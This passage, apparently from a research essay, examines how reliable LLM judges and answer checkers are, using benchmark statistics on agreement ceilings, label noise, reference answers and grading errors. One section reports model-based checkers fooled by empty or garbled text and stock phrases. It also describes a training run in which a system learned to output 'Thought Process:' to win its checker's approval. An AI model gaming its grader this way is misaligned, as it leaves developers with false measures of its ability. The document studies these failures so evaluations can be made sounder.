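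The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent. SummEval's experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first-round scores before the second. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's α, a relative of κ that handles several raters and graded scales. If they partly adopted each other's errors, those shared errors are counted as real differences in quality, and the calculated ceiling is too high. Taking 0.41 as a rough value for R₁ lowers the ceiling to 0.82, still far above the judge's score.

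On some datasets, label noise is negligible. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine annotators, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The ceiling on a judge's correlation with their average score is above 0.99, so random disagreement among the annotators can't explain why a judge departs from that average.

The ceiling is also useful when a judge's agreement drops on one part of a benchmark. Cumlin applied it to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how listeners will rate the quality of a speech recording:

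| Recordings | Correlation with listeners | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass-filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

If the program had stayed at 92% of the ceiling on the recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation there would have been about 0.64. So the less reliable ratings account for roughly half of the drop from 0.87 to 0.39, and the program accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because reliability falls both when listeners are careless and when the recordings are all of similar quality. A narrow range of quality also lowers the program's correlation, even if its errors are no larger.

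### Matching one expert is a low bar

Benchmark teams often use a simpler test, which is whether the judge agrees with an expert as well as a second expert does. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, each with a list of criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judge models marked the same responses. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at an average κ of 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535, compared with 0.589 between the experts themselves. The team concluded that the first two judges were on par with experts and chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

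A judge can meet this standard and still make many mistakes. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and two experts each get 10% of their verdicts wrong, independently. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of responses, for a κ of 0.64. A judge with the same error rate, also independent, would have a κ of 0.64 with each expert. But a judge that never erred would agree with each expert on 90% of responses, for a κ of 0.80, which is the square root of 0.64.

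By the same arithmetic, the ceiling for a single PRBench expert is roughly √0.589 = 0.77, well above GPT-4.1's 0.605, and the judge and the experts would each mark about one criterion in nine wrongly. These figures are rough because they assume independent errors and an even split between met and unmet criteria. Still, "as good as an expert" here means as good as one expert marking alone, who is wrong fairly often.

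Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used this comparison to test 54 judge models. Three experts and each judge compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave each no credit, half credit or full credit. Pairs of experts agreed at an average κ of 0.801. The researchers first required a judge's scores to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average score, and 36 judges passed. They then called a judge "human-like" if its average κ with the experts was within one standard deviation of the experts' own average, and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. They found 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones, led by Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813. They don't settle whether those four are more reliable than a person or oversimplify cases on which people reasonably differ.

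By the argument above, a perfect judge would agree with each expert at roughly √0.80 = 0.89, so it would also fall in the "super-consistent" group. A κ of 0.813 is therefore no reason for suspicion, though a judge with that score may still make errors. The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain, because the standard deviation is calculated from only three pairs of experts.

Another version of the comparison makes judges look better than they are. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. But the average of 16 people's scores is much less noisy than one person's scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, and the ceiling for correlation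 with the average of all 16 is about 0.87. The judge still beats a typical expert, but by less than the gap between the published figures, and is well below the ceiling.

So there are two standards, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both for its data. The first is how well a typical rater agrees with the consensus of the others, which the paper treats as human-level performance. The second is the square root of the consensus's reliability, which sets an upper limit for any predictor.

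He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the human-level standard on three software engineering benchmarks by comparing each rater with the median of the others. In one benchmark, six people rated commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. On the 200 messages whose explanations the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4 agreed with the median rating at an α of 0.63, while the raters agreed with each other at 0.40. But a single rater compared with the median of the other five reached 0.57, and the difference between GPT-4 and that rater was not statistically significant. On the full benchmarks, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

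Looking only at disputed items can also make a judge seem better than it is. On code summaries that raters disagreed about, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to agree with the median far better than the raters agreed with each other. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place, that human showed a lead of similar size. Two people will necessarily agree poorly on items chosen because they disagreed, so almost any third rater looks good by comparison. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, produced the same effect with a program that labelled items at random.

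### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

If noisy labels are lowering judges' scores, strong judges should score much higher on items with dependable labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made a large comparison of this kind in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judge models from nine providers on three judge benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. In each benchmark, the judge sees two responses to a question and chooses the better one.

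- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot responses. Its labels are expert preferences and include ties.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs with labels based on objective correctness, in mathematics, coding and other subjects. (It is unrelated to Bavaresco and colleagues' JUDGE-BENCH.)
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

| Benchmark | κ, weakest to strongest judge | Exact match, weakest to strongest judge |
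|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.96 |

Exact match is the share of comparisons on which the judge and the label agree, leaving out those that the experts called ties.

Judges that score very differently on JudgeBench score about the same on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had κ values of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but all three were between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.875 on JudgeBench and 0.489 on MT-Bench, so a general weakness at comparing responses can't explain the low MT-Bench figures.

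They don't prove that the MT-Bench labels are noisy either, because part of the contrast comes from how κ treats the labels. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between exact match and κ on MT-Bench to chance agreement among three balanced labels (first response, second response, tie). But if the three labels are equally common, chance agreement is a third, and the best judge's exact match of 0.849 would give a κ of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, not the reported 0.51. The likely reason for the lower value is that exact match leaves out ties, while κ appears to include them.

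Ties can lower κ considerably. Suppose the experts call 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between the two positions, while the judge always picks a winner and chooses each position half of the time. If the judge picks the experts' winner in 85% of the comparisons that have one, its exact match is 0.85, but it agrees with the experts on only 68% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 40%, so κ is 0.47, in the middle of the range that Norman and colleagues found. Even if the judge always picked the experts' winner when there was one, κ would be only 0.67.

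The exact-match column removes this effect, but the judges' scores on MT-Bench are still close together. The strongest judges score lower there than on JudgeBench, and the weakest score higher. We would expect this pattern if most MT-Bench comparisons were easy and the labels on the rest were nearly random. If 70% of comparisons had an obvious winner and 30% had a random label, a perfect judge would match 85% of the labels, and a mediocre one might match almost as many.

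But the judges may instead all favor a certain style of answer more than the experts do. They would then disagree with the experts on the same comparisons, however carefully the experts worked. Fresh labels from new experts would separate the two explanations. If the original labels were random, the new experts would often reverse them, and the judges would agree better with an average of many experts than with one. A difference in taste would remain however many experts were averaged. The benchmarks also measure different skills, so a judge could be excellent at spotting a wrong proof and mediocre at predicting which of two sound answers people prefer.

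Norman and colleagues also tested whether the judges gave the same verdicts when the grading was repeated. Qwen 3 8B nearly always did, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. But it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though each response appeared equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. All 21 judges had a negligible preference for longer responses.

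They recommend reporting κ alongside exact match, swapping the order of the responses, repeating each run at least three times, and testing on both a preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark. They suppressed the built-in reasoning of several models to make the judges comparable, so those models may do better in normal use.

### One judge and two panels

Labels can be consistent but misleading, just as Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were. In SummEval, five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries as the experts, on the same four qualities. Narayanan compared Qwen2.5-32B's scores with both panels' and found an average correlation across the four qualities of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

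A weak judge is unlikely to explain the low agreement with the crowdworkers. Narayanan repeated the test with six models of the same family, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, though not at every step, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average scores also correlated only weakly with the crowdworkers', at 0.01 to 0.07 depending on the quality rated.

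The crowdworkers did not answer at random either. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the average of all five had a reliability of 0.83 for coherence, slightly above the experts' 0.79. The expert ceiling would not prevent a wrong conclusion here. Someone with only the crowd labels would calculate a ceiling of 0.91, see a judge with a correlation of 0.03 on coherence, and conclude that the judge was useless.

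Both panels look reliable because reliability measures only whether raters agree with each other. The Spearman–Brown formula counts everything the raters share as quality, including things unrelated to the summaries. If five people all gave higher scores to summaries of interesting articles, their average would be highly reliable but would not show which system writes better summaries.

Narayanan found evidence of a problem like this by calculating how much of the variance in scores is due to the system that wrote the summary. This involves averaging each system's scores over all 100 articles and dividing the variance of those 16 averages by the variance of all the scores. The result, η², is 0 if every system has the same average and 1 if the system completely determines the score. The same calculation works for articles.

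| Scores from | Share due to the system | Share due to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Five crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' scores vary with the article but not detectably with the system, so they can't validate a judge meant to compare systems, even if they measure something else well.

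A large system share doesn't prove that scores are right. The judge's share may be larger than the experts' only because the judge responds strongly to features that differ between systems, such as length, although length turned out to explain little of it. A small share can also be accurate if the systems are equally good. The experts' small share is suspicious here because another panel found clear differences between the same systems.

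Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels diverged, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are poor raters. The experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores, while the crowdworkers had one anonymous round, so the panels differ in procedure as well as expertise. The result also comes from one dataset. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges, and only SummEval made this check possible for individual items. Most of the others lack two separate panels or merge their ratings into one label, which hides any disagreement between them.

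### Items with more than one defensible rating

The expert ceiling assumes that each response has one right rating, which experts report with some error. That assumption fails on the tasks studied in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The paper uses the term *response set* for all the ratings that a person considers reasonable for a response. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic may have a response set of "yes", "no", or both. Most annotation projects use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one.

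Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that more labelling can't restore. Suppose 70% of raters call a comment non-toxic and 30% call it toxic. Perhaps 70% are sure it is harmless and 30% are sure it is toxic, or perhaps 40% are sure it is harmless and 60% find both answers reasonable and choose one at random. Both cases produce the same labels. But if a website wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic, it should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. The paper proves that forced choices reveal raters' response sets, meaning the answers each rater finds reasonable, only when the task has a separate option for each possible set, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable.

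This can lead a team to select the wrong judge. Suppose "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers for 30% of comments, and human raters usually answer "no" for these. Judge A identifies the same comments as ambiguous but answers "yes" for them. Judge B misreads 10% of all comments but otherwise answers as the humans do. Judge A disagrees with the human labels on nearly 30% of comments and Judge B on about 10%, so the team picks Judge B, even though Judge A interprets the comments more accurately.

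To measure how often this happens, the researchers compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They collected forced choices and response sets from the models. They had only forced choices from humans, so they simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how people resolve ambiguous cases. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced-choice labels, while Mistral Small came seventh of eight. But Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove matched the human decisions 30% less well. The size of the effect depends on the simulation, but the models differed widely in how they resolved ambiguous items, so there is little reason to expect them all to resolve those items as people do.

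Ratings that allow several answers avoid the problem. For each response, the judge is scored on how closely its shares of "yes" and "no" match the shares of raters who include each answer in their set. Collecting such ratings for a whole dataset is expensive, but in the experiments, 100 paired forced-choice and multiple-answer ratings were enough to correct most of the error in the rest. Where only forced choices exist, comparing the judge's full distribution of answers with the humans' usually worked better than comparing it with the majority vote. The simplest remedy is to write instructions for handling ambiguous cases.

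Multi-label ratings also change what counts as expert disagreement. Two experts who gave different labels may each have considered the other's label reasonable. Such items lower the ceiling under forced choice, even though neither expert made a mistake and either label would be acceptable from a judge.

### Signs of weak judges and of weak labels

Disagreement with unanimous expert labels is good evidence against a judge, because those labels contain little random error. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset in which five annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, Claude 3 Sonnet looked as good as a human, because its agreement with the majority label (α = 0.72) was slightly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (α = 0.70). But on the 58% of items with a unanimous label, it disagreed with 11% of the labels.

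Newer judges can have the same problem. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on code summaries to which three raters had given the same score for content. The judges agreed with those scores at an α of only 0.52 to 0.68, no better overall than the older judges from the original studies. This suggests that they understood the code but applied the criterion differently from the raters.

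Experts agree perfectly on unanimous items only because those items were selected for agreement, so their agreement is not a fair standard for the judge. Chance-corrected measures can also drop sharply when nearly all the unanimous labels are the same. On commit messages with unanimous ratings for how well they explain a change, Claude Opus 4.8 had an α of −0.03, which He and colleagues attribute to the skewed scores.

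Other observations also point one way or the other, and each has at least one rival explanation:

| Observation | Points to | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree with labels that independent experts gave unanimously | Weak judges | The judge's prompt and the experts' instructions describe different criteria |
| The judge is far below √R_k and below a held-out expert | Weak judges | The panel consistently rated something other than the intended quality |
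| Agreement with the labels keeps rising as judges get stronger | Weak judges | Stronger judges also reproduce the experts' biases better |
| Agreement rises markedly when each label averages more experts | Weak labels | The judge may still fall short of the new, higher ceiling |
| Strong judges bunch together on these labels but separate on items with objective answers | Weak labels | The judges share a taste that the experts lack, or the labels include many ties |
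| A second expert panel can't predict the labels either | Weak labels | The second panel is the one at fault |
| The labels barely differ between systems | Weak labels | The systems are equally good at what the experts rated |

When all the experts make the same mistake, a good judge can look weak. If three experts rely on the same wrong reference answer, their labels are unanimous, R_k is close to 1, and a judge that solves the problem correctly appears to be wrong. One warning sign is that agreement with the labels falls as judges get stronger, because better judges reject the wrong answer more often. To confirm that the labels are wrong, someone has to work through the problem without the reference answer.

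## Why would a judge be wrong whichever system it grades, and what repairs it?

If the experts agree with each other and a second panel confirms their labels, but a judge still misgrades many responses from every system, the problem is in the judge or the material it works from. It can have several causes, and a repair for one may do nothing for another or make it worse.

### The judge cannot solve the problem itself

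A judge model that sees only a question and a response has to work out whether the response is right. If it can't solve the problem, it has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the argument is fluent and looks complete. Wrong answers from good systems usually have both qualities.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, both from GPT-4o, so a judge can't easily rely on differences in style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if it changed its choice when the order changed. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Tan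 and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is especially hard on GPT-4o, because it selects the questions on which that model was unsure.

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *LiveBench* by using no judge models. They argued that such judges break down on hard questions, so they used only questions with objective answers that a program can check.

Judges have improved greatly since then. The best one in Norman and colleagues' 2026 comparison matched 96% of JudgeBench's labels, but those questions were chosen to be hard for a 2024 model. A new benchmark is hard because the best current systems fail on it, and its judge is usually one of those systems or a closely related one. Without a reference answer, the judge is likely to be least reliable on the questions that make the benchmark hard.

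*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training language models, describes a checker that graded without reference answers. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, also fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the systems it graded became stronger, and at 0.17 it would accept 83% of wrong answers. The same weakness can therefore make hard questions look harder than they are and strong systems look better than they are.

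A team can test for this cause by having the judge answer the benchmark's questions itself, then comparing how often it agrees with experts on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Six models answered all of them, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human verdicts. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

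In one experiment, GPT-4o judged which of two responses was correct, using its own answer to the question as a reference. Its agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered wrongly.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer repairs this. Every judge agreed better with the experts when it had an expert-written reference, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with such references than GPT-4o did without them. In the paper's first version, GPT-4o with an expert-written reference reached a κ of 0.80 even on the questions it had answered wrongly. The reference makes grading easier because the judge only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models with a reference could grade answers to questions they had failed.

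Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference given to the judges | κ with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. A team can therefore have a strong model draft the references and pay experts only to check them, which is cheaper than having experts write them.

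### The reference is wrong, or is the wrong thing to show

The last row of the table shows how much a judge depends on its reference. If the reference is wrong, a correct response doesn't match it, and a judge that relies on it rejects the response. Most incorrect responses don't match it either, because few contain the same mistake, so the judge still rejects them. Krumdick and colleagues found this pattern, with few false acceptances and very many false rejections. The judges only occasionally detected that the reference was wrong and overruled it. The unrelated reference didn't have this effect, probably because a judge can easily detect that it belongs to another question.

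A wrong reference makes a competent judge too harsh on every system that answers that item correctly. When the researchers checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, they found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Regrading the same responses without the reference can help find such items. If a strong judge accepts an answer without the reference but rejects it when given the reference, an expert should check the reference before anyone changes the judge.

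Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on seven public datasets, changing only what they saw. For news summaries, it reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge scored 0.565 with neither the article nor a reference summary, and 0.552 with a correct reference summary but no article. When the judge had the article, adding the reference summary undid 82% of the article's gain in precision. One article supports many accurate summaries, so a difference from the reference is poor evidence of an error. The reference did help on questions with a single answer.

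These judges needed the source that the response was supposed to follow. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but flagged it when also given the passages.

A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing source. On a collection of fact-checking data called LLM-AggreFact, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges didn't need all of it, since the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the errors they could find with the full text. (Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory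 failed, so the measurements are more dependable than the explanation.)

In *RAVEL* (2026), judges compared pieces of writing that 36 expert annotators had rated, and a high-quality reference improved agreement with the experts more than any other part of the set-up. This seems to contradict the result on summaries, but the judges had different tasks. A good example may be a useful standard for ranking writing by quality, whereas Kumar and colleagues' judges were looking for factual errors and needed the facts. A team can test whether a reference helps its own judge by grading the same expert-labelled responses with and without it.

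### The judge finds the error but deducts too little

A judge with a correct reference can still give too many marks. Mao, Xu and colleagues studied this in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), using 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems, 16 per problem, converted to text. They also had a range of language models write 224 answers to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts marked both sets, and then four judge models marked them using the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme.

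| Judge | Mean squared error, model-written | Mean squared error, student-written | Off by 2+ points, model-written | Off by 2+ points, student-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A mean squared error of 2.96 means a typical error of about 1.7 points, on problems worth, for example, 14 points. Disagreement among experts can't explain errors this large. When a second person marked 50 of the student answers, 82% of the scores matched exactly, the mean squared error was 0.18, and no scores differed by two points or more.

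These figures measure the size of the errors but not their direction. To find the direction, Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases, the disagreement was over how severely to penalise a mistake, and the judge often gave partial credit for work that followed from it. In another 20, the judge penalised a gap in the logic too lightly. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. In all four cases that the paper describes in full, the judge's score was too high, by five to nine points.

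In one of them, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a "major error" but gave credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong function. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one. Gemini awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2.

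In another case, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both mistakes and deducted one point for the first and three for the second. It gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

The judge's written reasons therefore help in choosing a repair. If they don't mention the error that the experts penalised, the judge missed it and may need a better reference or a stronger model. If they do mention it, the judge found the error but applied a different standard from the experts, and a stronger model may not help.

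Changing the standard was difficult. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of student answers it misgraded by at least two points from 28.7% to 34.8%. Taking a vote among several copies of the judge instead raised it to 31.2%. Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% exact agreement when shown two marked answers to the same problem. The researchers rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a clean, standard form, but the scores for 89% of them were still off by at least two points.

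Mao and colleagues propose training judges on expert marks as a next step. Another option is to have the judge list the errors and have a program deduct a fixed number of points for each type. This should help with the two cases above, where the judge gave the right reasons but the wrong marks.

The judges did better on model-written answers, the kind an AI benchmark normally contains. But in Bavaresco and colleagues' datasets, judges agreed with people more closely about human-written text. Which kind of text judges grade better may depend on the task, so a judge validated on student essays or examination papers needs a separate test on AI outputs.

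A judge is more likely to mark generously when it has nothing to compare a response with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good on their own.

But a judge that seems lenient may only be disagreeing with one strict expert. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar-examination question that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three judge models noted the omission and gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0. One human examiner gave it 1 for the same omission, and compared with that examiner alone, the judges look lenient, as in the mathematics cases. The other two examiners gave it 7 and 8, so the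 human average was 5.3, close to the judges' scores.

Some judge models are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, although people accepted 72.0% of its answers. The judge's sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Telling this judge to be stricter, as one might tell the judges in *RealMath-Eval*, would increase the error. A team should therefore compare a judge's average mark with the experts', or its sensitivity with its specificity, before deciding which way to adjust it.

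### A rule-based checker rejects an unexpected form

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. It doesn't have to solve the problem or decide how many marks to give, but it recognises only the forms its programmers anticipated. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equal answers that rules may treat as different.

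When three popular checkers graded answers to mathematics problems, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, their sensitivity fell to 0.78, so they rejected more than a fifth of the correct answers. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000 at a κ of 0.93.

The problem is worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers had an average sensitivity of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics but 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. Science answers probably vary more in form, since they include units, names and short phrases as well as numbers.

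This can greatly affect a leaderboard. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly in both mathematics and science, and a checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the checker's sensitivity is 0.90 in mathematics, the system scores 81% there. If its sensitivity is 0.47 in science, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured for one checker, the system scores 42%. A reader would conclude that the science benchmark was much harder, or that the system was poor at science.

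The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger systems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong systems solve, because the rules handle the answers to those problems badly. If so, the best systems lose the most points, and progress at the top of the leaderboard looks slower than it is.

Some of these errors come from software settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. In another study, changing how the final answer was located in a response moved scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. These faults are easy to fix once someone knows about them, and the obvious way to find them is to read a sample of rejected responses. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct.

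That percentage depends on how many responses were correct as well as on how often the checker errs, so it is not the checker's error rate. If a system gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and the checker has a sensitivity of 0.85, it rejects 120 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 37.5% of the rejected answers are correct. If the system gets only 20% right, the same checker rejects 30 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, so less than 4% of the rejected answers are correct.

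Other grading programs make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. A test suite for code runs a submitted program on a limited set of inputs, so it can accept a program that fails on others. Expanding the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Adding tests repairs this error, while an answer checker needs to accept more forms of an answer. But the added tests can also be wrong. In MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, and inspection found that only about half of those accepted programs were faulty.

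### What a model-based checker gains and risks

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, so many teams use one in place of the rules or after them. But the model may also accept wrong answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the pass-rate formula, a system that answers half the problems correctly would score about 45% with the rule-based checker and 59% with the model-based one, so the benchmark would look a little too hard with the first and clearly too easy with the second.

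A hybrid avoids part of this risk. The rules grade every answer first, and the model sees only the answers that the rules reject. If the rules accept 84% of correct answers and the model then accepts half of the remaining ones, the combined sensitivity is

0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92

Specificity can only fall when a model rechecks the answers that the rules reject, because the model may accept some wrong ones. If the rules reject 99% of wrong answers and the model rejects 95% of those it rechecks, the combined specificity is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that a hybrid raised sensitivity by about three points over rules alone, while more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. They used small models for the second check, so the gain could be larger with current ones.

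Model-based checkers can also accept responses that contain no answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave them empty characters, garbled text and similar patterns, and some checkers that write out their reasoning often accepted these. Checkers that return a verdict directly were much harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models are old, but the tests show that a checker that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail on strange ones.

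The danger is greatest when developers train a system against the same checker that scores it, because the system can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. In one training run described in the survey, more than 94% of the system's outputs became "Thought Process:". Such outputs should be rare on a benchmark that plays no part in training. A simple rule that rejects empty responses before they reach the checker removes some of the risk.

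### One instruction asks for several judgments

A judge asked to "decide whether this proof is correct" has to compare the conclusion with the reference, check each step, look for missing cases and decide which faults matter. A single verdict doesn't show which of these tasks the judge got wrong, and success at one can hide failure at another. In *RealMath-Eval*, a student found the right area of a triangle but left out much of the required argument. Gemini inferred the missing algebra from the correct result and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

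The usual repair is to ask the judge about each requirement separately. This makes its task more definite and lets the team validate each check on its own. *EUDAIMONIA*'s judge assessed flattery and invented personal experiences separately, so the team could see that it was much worse at recognising flattery. Stating the requirements clearly can also reduce false complaints. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating them removed an average of 3.59 false complaints per error-free response. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88.

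Splitting the task into separate questions does not guarantee accurate answers to them. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that graded medical responses on individual criteria. It marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and 6.8% of met criteria as unmet.

Those errors add up if a response must meet every criterion to pass. With five criteria and independent errors, this judge would pass a flawless response only 0.932⁵ = 70% of the time. If it always made its errors on the same responses, the figure would be 93%. The true value is probably somewhere between, since the same model makes all five decisions. A benchmark can therefore look harder because its designers added more checks. If the score is instead the share of criteria met, a flawless response would receive about 93% of the marks on average, however many criteria there are.

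A team that splits its judge into separate checks should compare both the combined verdict and each check with expert labels. It can also run the old single prompt on the same responses to see whether the gain in specificity is worth the loss in sensitivity.

### Confirming that a repair worked

A repaired judge nearly always does better on the examples used to repair it, so that improvement can be misleading. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 model outputs for faithfulness to the input and revised a judge prompt, running it on a DeepSeek model, to match those labels more closely. When they tested it on 108 held-out labelled outputs, DeepSeek's weighted κ fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Another judge model, Kimi, stayed level with the same prompt, at 0.712 and 0.711, so the researchers chose Kimi. A team that tries many prompts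 on the same held-out labels will eventually fit those too, and then needs a new set.

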